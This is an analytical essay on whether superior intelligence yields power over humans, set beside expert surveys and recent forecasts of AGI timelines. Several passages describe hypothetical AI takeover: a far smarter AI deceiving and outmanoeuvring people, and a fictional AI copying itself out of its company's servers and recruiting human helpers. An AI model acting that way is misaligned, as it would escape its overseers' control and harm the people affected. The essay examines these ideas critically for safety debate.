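Noah Smith doubts that the answer matters as much as people in the industry think. In his introduction to Naam's article, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he questions whether the debate over AI safety should revolve around one. The model gives this some support. In the slow case, with b at 0.8 and c at 0.6, progress fades if the number of chips is fixed. If the supply of computing power instead doubles every year, and the number of AI researchers grows with it, progress settles at a steady three doublings of software quality a year, with no singularity at any date.

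## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

The usual fear is that the more intelligent side would decide what happens to the other, whether machines pull ahead of people within a year or over several decades. Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings to suit one's aims, even when others object. Intelligence clearly helps with that, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the stronger claim that a large enough lead in intelligence brings control over people almost automatically.

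### The gorilla problem

The best-known form of this fear is the "gorilla problem", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide about forests, mines and hunting. Russell thinks the problem may have a solution, and proposes building machines that stay unsure what people want and therefore defer to them.

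Yudkowsky and Soares make a prediction out of the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting events and at steering them towards a chosen outcome, and they credit it with humanity's dominance over other animals. They expect people to lose any conflict with a machine that is far better at both. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

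1. A far more intelligent agent can predict people much better than they can predict it.
2. It can therefore deceive, persuade or outmanoeuvre them.
3. So whenever its aims conflict with theirs, it gets its way.
4. Its aims will conflict with theirs, badly enough to be fatal.

Few people who fear AI seem to rest their case mainly on the gap in intelligence. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Their September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes and includes 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Only six chains of reasoning, from four speakers, depend mainly on the idea that a vastly more intelligent AI could model and exploit people, who couldn't control it or bargain with it. Fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, start from a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Seven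 speakers fear that a few companies or states will use AI to dominate everyone else, which doesn't require the AI to escape anyone's control.

Probably more than six of the guests believe in the gap, because someone who mentioned both the gap and the goals could have been counted under either heading. By contrast, three speakers argued that intelligence and autonomy are separable, so a machine could be highly intelligent and still do as people tell it.

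### Chimpanzees and leopards

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks beyond people and gorillas to other pairs of species. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but they don't control these cats, which quite often kill them. The post finds no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls the region or wipes out whatever threatens it. It concludes that people crossed some divide that other animals have not, and that a similar divide between people and machines is possible but far from certain.

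Several readers replied that the divide was one of accumulated knowledge, which machines could build up too. Another objected, much as Vinding does, that machines' only advantage over people in doing this would be speed, but a large enough advantage in speed can decide a conflict.

One reader suggested that intelligence became really useful only when it could produce weapons, such as the bow and arrow, that were better than those other animals are born with. Another thought shelter and stored food came first. In either case, a clever animal needs materials it can turn into an advantage, and machines would start with far more of these than early humans did.

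Bostrom's book has a chapter on the powers a superintelligence would have, which lists strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and self-improvement. The writer David Chapman is therefore too harsh when he complains that the literature on AI risk rarely examines these powers, and "never in detail". But he is right that a list of skills doesn't show how much each would achieve against people who resist.

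### When the cleverer side gives way

Yudkowsky and others often use chess to illustrate how a superior mind wins. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither player can refuse to play. A reader of the same post used a model from biology to point out that many real conflicts are different.

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight, and the loser of a fight loses C through injury. Doves share with other doves and give way to hawks. Two hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average, so if C is greater than V, a population of hawks does badly and doves can spread. The mixture settles where the two types do equally well, with hawks making up a share V/C of the population. If V is 2 and C is 10, one animal in five is a hawk. This may help to explain why stags often yield to a rival without a fight.

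The same game is called Chicken when the players are two drivers on a collision course instead of animals. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, even a cleverer opponent has to swerve to avoid a crash, and predicting the outcome better doesn't help. People might similarly deter a superintelligence from disobeying by committing themselves to destroy something it values, such as its data centres, if it does.

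But the threat works only if the machine believes it and can't remove it first. People who can switch off only one building pose little threat to an AI with copies in a dozen countries. A cleverer player may also foresee the standoff and make its own irreversible commitment first. So the example shows that the cleverer side doesn't always win, but it offers people little reassurance unless they keep the means to carry out the threat.

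### Why the cleverest people don't rule

Presidents and billionaires are seldom the most intelligent people in their countries. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), cites research in which people with higher IQs were not proportionately more successful. It also cites a study in which, among the very highest earners, cognitive ability declined slightly as earnings rose.

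These findings are compatible with a real effect of intelligence on power. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten million adults and that the correlation between intelligence and political success is 0.3. The most intelligent person would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, but their expected political success would be only 0.3 × 5.2, or about 1.6 standard deviations above average. That is higher than roughly 94 percent of the population, but far below the level needed to become president. Someone else would usually hold that office, because political success also depends on luck, ambition, charm and family connections.

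If the relationship between intelligence and success were the same at every level of intelligence, a mind would have to be about 17 standard deviations above average for its expected success to match that of the country's most successful politician. No person has come close to that level, so human careers can't show whether the relationship holds that far out. The best reply to the example of presidents and billionaires is therefore that differences within a species may be too small to show what a much larger difference would do.

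The reply is less convincing if the human range is already wide, as it is in chess and mathematics. In that case, history contains many large differences in ability, and they mostly led to prizes and professorships rather than power. But many gifted mathematicians never wanted to rule anyone, and each had only one body and needed sleep. The people who did gain power worked through armies, parties and companies, and a machine that can run thousands of copies of itself could be such an organisation on its own.

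### Hawking's cat

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski attacked the link between intelligence and power in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He reconstructed Bostrom's case from six premises:

- Thinking minds exist.
- They arise from ordinary physics.
- Many other kinds of mind are possible, including more intelligent ones.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
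- A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics.
- It would want to improve itself.

None of these premises is about power. They may support the conclusion that a machine will become very intelligent, but predicting disaster also requires assuming that the machine could make people do what it wants.

Ceglowski's counterexample was Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but his far greater intelligence was no use if the cat didn't want to go in. Ceglowski added that Einstein, who could use his arms, might also have failed and been scratched. Groups of people can also fail against less intelligent animals. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were damaging crops, but the birds scattered and most got away.

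Hawking, however, could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. A mind that can't do physical work can get people to do it if it can talk to, pay or persuade them, and much work isn't physical. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that 60 percent of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. People also trap monkeys by offering them food, even though monkeys are much better than cats at seeing through tricks.

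The examples also cover too short a period. A cat may get its way on one occasion, but people decide whether it breeds, what it eats and when it sees a vet. The emus beat the soldiers, but a bounty later proved more effective, and in 1934 hunters claimed it on about 57,000 emus within six months. Ceglowski showed that a more intelligent creature can lose a particular encounter when the other side refuses to cooperate. Over many encounters, the side that can change its methods has a large advantage. To keep a machine from using that advantage, people would have to notice its early attempts and respond before it found a better method.

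### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the most developed alternative to the gorilla comparison. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed societies without becoming a rival species. They think the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded reasoning about AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they replace them with capability and power. Capability is what a system can do. Power is the ability to modify one's environment, and it depends on the surroundings as well as the system.

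Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI should be compared with people who have AI, not with the unaided human brain. People today have much the same brains as people before agriculture, but they have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge, and AI is another such tool. People also control the environment in which an AI acts. For example, a system that can plan a perfect bank transfer can't move any money if the bank requires two employees to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

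Distinguishing capability from power reveals a gap in the argument for catastrophe. A superintelligence on a computer with no network connection and no one to talk to would have enormous capability but almost no power.

People who expect superintelligence to take over argue that limits on its access wouldn't hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is a tool people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. A capable enough system might find a flaw in a bank's software or persuade the bank's employees to help it. In a fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI copies itself out of its company's computers, gets hold of money and has people work for it. Often an AI wouldn't need to break in, because companies hand over access when it saves them time. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company that adds human checks moves more slowly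 than a competitor that skips them.

Neither side can settle by definition whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Two-person approval and limited permissions have worked against clever human fraudsters, though not always. Nobody has tested them against an opponent that outmatches a fraudster as much as a chess engine outmatches a club player. Institutions can withhold power from an intelligent system only while the people in them want to and can tell when it is misbehaving.

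Narayanan accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks the work people still do between automated tasks is essential for staying in control, even when it slows things down. He argues that people don't have to supervise every task as long as they have enough points at which to step in. He thinks full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could break this balance between automation and human control. He considers that closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power or a definition of superintelligence.

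### What intelligence can do with a fixed number of factories

Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and an economist, express the point about surroundings mathematically. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, each using labour and its own kind of capital. The intelligence sector includes any task that someone could do remotely. The sectors' outputs, P and I, combine into total output Y. In their main case, P and I are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. For example, a restaurant needs a cook as well as a recipe, and Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that dramatically increases how much people enjoy food.

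How much more intelligence can achieve depends on how easily it can replace physical inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, and the dividing line is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula is

Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

With P fixed at 1, output can never exceed 2, however large I becomes. With an elasticity of 2, the formula is

Y = ((√P + √I) / 2)²

and output grows without limit. The table uses these invented elasticities. It also shows the share of income that goes to the physical sector if each input earns what it adds to output.

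| Intelligence (I) | Output, complements | Physical share | Output, substitutes | Physical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 99.9% | 266 | 3% |

Kording and Marinescu call the levelling-off in the second column intelligence saturation. They base their elasticity on estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, which are below 1. Those estimates describe past manufacturing, and the elasticity may rise if machines learn to replace physical goods and services with virtual ones.

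If intelligence and physical capacity are complements and only intelligence becomes abundant, nearly all the income goes to the workers and owners in the physical sector. People who control land, power stations and factories would then have a strong bargaining position, even against a superintelligence. If the two inputs are substitutes, they would lose this advantage.

But the result holds only while P stays fixed. If P also rises tenfold, the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 20, and intelligent machines might be able to raise P by designing robots and building factories. The model also describes only how much an economy produces and assumes that owners keep what they own. Saturation is therefore a better argument against explosive growth than against a takeover, since someone who seizes a power station gains control of it without increasing output.

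### Goals, numbers and speed

Control by a more intelligent species need not be fatal. In 1981 a census found only about 250 mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. By 2016 about 600 lived there, because people had decided to protect them. Humans had as much power over gorillas during the recovery as during the decline, but human goals had changed. A prediction of catastrophe therefore needs a premise about machines' goals as well as their greater intelligence.

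Machines would not have to be hostile to be dangerous, though. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economist Smith (2026) describes being bitten by a pet rabbit that was only trying to move a towel. The bite needed ointment and a plaster, whereas a tiger making the same mistake would have killed its owner. Smith concludes that humanity's destiny is now mostly out of its own hands. The comparison shows that a powerful creature can be dangerous by accident, but it doesn't connect danger with intelligence, because tigers are dangerous for their strength and people still keep them in zoos.

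Power also depends on numbers. One person stranded among chimpanzees, without tools or companions, would control very little. Millions of AI workers no cleverer than people could gain a great deal of power if they acted together, though it is uncertain whether they would. Some optimists in Truong and colleagues' study expect rival AI systems to hold one another in check. That might well stop any one of them from taking over, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people. Rivalry among humans has not helped gorillas, and armed conflict around their forests has made them harder to protect.

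The remaining premise concerns speed, which matters because people who have lost some control may still have time to take it back. An intelligence explosion would matter most to this premise. Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. But if he is right that AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion, preventing one would not solve the gorilla problem.

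Slower progress would still help, since developers could find faults in a weaker system and correct them before building a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradual change offers much protection. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, another online supplement to their book, they point out that the transition from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from humanity's point of view but fast by the standards of evolution, and industrialisation was faster still.

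People can also lose control gradually, without any conflict. A hospital might let AI take over its ordering one year, its staff rotas the next and its patient records after that, each time for good reasons. Ten years later the hospital could still switch the AI off, but it might no longer employ anyone who knew how to manage without it.

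## What surveys and forecasters say

The faster machines pull ahead, the less time people would have to notice that they were losing control. Forecasts about this often merge three questions: when AI will match people, how soon after that it will far exceed them, and how likely an intelligence explosion is. Someone could expect AI to match people by 2030 and still think it would need another century to get far beyond them. A forecast date for AGI is therefore weak evidence of how far AI might later exceed people.

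### Four surveys of researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Half of the 170 who replied gave 2040 or earlier as the year by which such a machine would be 50 percent likely. Müller and Bostrom also asked them to assume that such a machine existed and estimate the chance of one that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimate was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

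The second figure depended a lot on who replied. The largest group, 72 people, had attended an AGI conference that Müller and Bostrom hosted, and their median estimate for thirty years was 90 percent. Among 29 of the most-cited authors in AI, it was 50 percent. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that these 29 were the only leading experts in the sample.

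Later surveys drew on a broader group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, of whom 352 replied. It used a stricter standard than earlier surveys, asking about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part, 15 percent of those contacted.

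| Survey | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Far better within 2 years | Far better within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (lower bar) | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 10% | 60% |

The date in the third column moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The figures in the last two columns didn't change. That may be because researchers can learn from a new model how close AI is to human ability, but very little about what would happen after AI surpassed it.

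The 2047 date is a forecast for human-level AI, not superintelligence. The median estimates are a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047 and a 60 percent chance that vastly better machines would follow within thirty years. Multiplying them gives a 30 percent chance of both. This figure is rough, because 1,714 people answered the first question and 282 the second.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A system that drafted contracts only as well as a good lawyer, but at a thousandth of the price, would therefore count. The 60 percent is probably higher than respondents would have given for a large gap in ability alone.

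AI Impacts asked another 299 people about an intelligence explosion. They read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these people, 29 percent thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The answers in 2016 were almost the same. But the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a person might accept it and still expect no explosion.

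Another 298 people estimated the chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after human-level AI. Their median estimates were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. The 80 percent is higher than the 60 percent for vastly better machines. If the difference isn't due to chance, it suggests that some researchers expect an explosion of technology without a large gap in ability between machines and humans. Millions of copies of a human-level researcher might produce that result.

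### Seventy years between two wordings

In the 2023 survey, some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second's in 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating every task. The people asked about occupations first had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task". A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

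A second difference in wording doubled the forecast time to human-level AI. Half of the participants named the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs should give matching answers to both questions. The forecast for a 50 percent chance was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

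Wording can affect answers far more when people have little information. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the size of the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events and their odds.

In 2016, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Neither seniority nor the number of citations predicted a researcher's date. Both groups seem to have had access to the same evidence about AI, so much of the disagreement probably came from general attitudes to technology.

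### Forecasts made last month

As of early 2026, no larger or newer survey of researchers had replaced the 2023 one, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review found that both prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Forecasters who kept moving the date earlier for more than three years had probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

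Forecasters revised their predictions again this November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, made the largest revision. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

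In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the same group's dates had become only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. The forecasters acknowledge this and have looked for the cause, but have no firm answer. A miss of that size within three months is a reason to doubt the new dates too, although it doesn't show whether they are too early or too late.

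The group supports its new forecast with several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the gains that staff report from using AI gives mid-2028, and keeping only the runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. Their agreement adds only limited support, because the methods rely heavily on a few months of data from one company and METR's estimate has a wide interval.

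Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions are in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also warns that "timelines" can refer to different events, from the first system with a given ability to the point when people can no longer change the outcome.

According to Dwarkesh Patel, the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

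Earlier in 2026, Patel, whose podcast has become a main venue for these debates, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind defended a slower view against Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

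| Forecaster | What the AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | At least equal the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | Take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Be able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Beat any human expert, through an explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
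| Erdil | Beat any human expert, through an explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | Even odds by 2040 |

What Patel calls superintelligence only has to equal the best human experts, so it needn't exceed any of them at their own subject.

### What divides Patel and Erdil

Patel's view changed largely because of how fast AI has advanced in mathematics. Language models made their discoveries there mostly by persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, and Patel argues that AI research advances the same way. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know which changes improve its models, even if nobody can explain why. Working through thousands of small ideas would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

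The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address the time and computing power needed to check ideas. A computer can check most proofs with little computation, but testing whether a new design improves a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips. AI researchers would have to choose which ideas to test, and the evidence on how well they choose is mixed.

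Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. That suggests a tireless searcher could save years. But Douglas knows which combination worked, and a searcher in 2015 would have had to find it among many that didn't.

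Erdil says that he and people like Kokotajlo differ mainly in how likely they think a "software-only singularity" is, the kind of explosion on a fixed supply of chips that Eth and Davidson describe. Such an explosion might fit ten years of progress into six months, but only if the feedback loop continued through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak, and gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

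METR's finding supports the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research, which Patel's argument depends on, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up would continue with a fixed supply of chips.

Forecasters also disagree about which skills are hard for machines. Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, discussed this in a podcast on why people's dates for AGI differ. Some people expect superhuman researchers, a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, to transform the world. Others expect the change to come from automating a wide range of everyday work, which requires practical skills such as agency and common sense that machines have been slow to acquire. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. Fixing them will take longer if it requires data from the real world.

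Erdil's two forecasts are compatible. If an explosion before 2029 would also lead quickly to full automation, it accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 50% chance he gives full automation by 2040, and slower progress between 2029 and 2040 accounts for the other 30. He has changed his forecast since an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he put the full automation of remote work about thirty years away.

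Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their reputations suggest. Erdil's 20 percent probability of an intelligence explosion means odds of one to four, and Kokotajlo's 50 percent means even odds. A single observation four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would therefore bring Erdil to 50 percent. Software that kept improving faster on a fixed number of chips might be such an observation. Both already think either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

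### Old predictions and what happened

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

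Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates look much better today than they did ten years ago, and better than the views of most specialists. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41 percent answered "never" and another 41 percent said it would take more than fifty years. Only nine expected it within 25 years, or by 2031.

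A forecaster can get the date right with a poor argument. Kurzweil relied mainly on the growth of computing power, while Anthropic's Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. People also remember the forecasters whose dates still look possible and forget the rest. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away when his book came out, Müller and Bostrom's own median was 27 years away, and the 2047 date was 24 years away in 2023. Last month's forecasts differ because most of them concern the next three years, so we will soon be able to check them.

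The surveys also contain smaller predictions that events have already tested. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but last month Erdil was still predicting laundry at roughly human speed for 2027. The mathematics forecast was far too late and the laundry forecast too early, so no single correction, such as moving every date ten years earlier, would fix both.

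Their forecasts also did not improve steadily. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the version of the survey published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that researchers had also considered in 2016. The later forecasts were further off for 15 of them, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027, which was their most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measures they could check was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. But by November,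 the speed-up they attribute to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This is a good record so far for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, but its prediction of superintelligence is still untested.

### Few forecasts of a chimpanzee-sized gap

Nearly all of these forecasts could come true without AI far surpassing human intelligence. An AI slightly better than the best expert in every field would meet the definitions used by Patel and the AI Futures Project, yet it would be more like a very good human colleague than like a person among chimpanzees. The surveys' phrases "greatly surpasses" and "vastly better" come closest to the claim that machines would dwarf human intelligence, but the surveys don't specify how much better, so two people who both answered 60 percent may have had quite different machines in mind.

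Kurzweil forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He based the figure on amounts of computation, which, like transistor counts, are a poor measure of intelligence.

Last month's forecasts deserve some weight on whether AI will soon do most AI research, because the forecasters can use recent trends and will learn within a year or two whether they were right. The surveys deserve less weight on dates, because rewording the questions changed the answers by decades. Even a perfect record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive would be poor evidence that someone can predict whether AI will surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees, because no prediction of that kind has yet been tested.

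A better survey would describe the machine in terms that could be checked, such as Google DeepMind's comparison with a whole research field. Respondents would still be guessing, but they would all have the same machine in mind.
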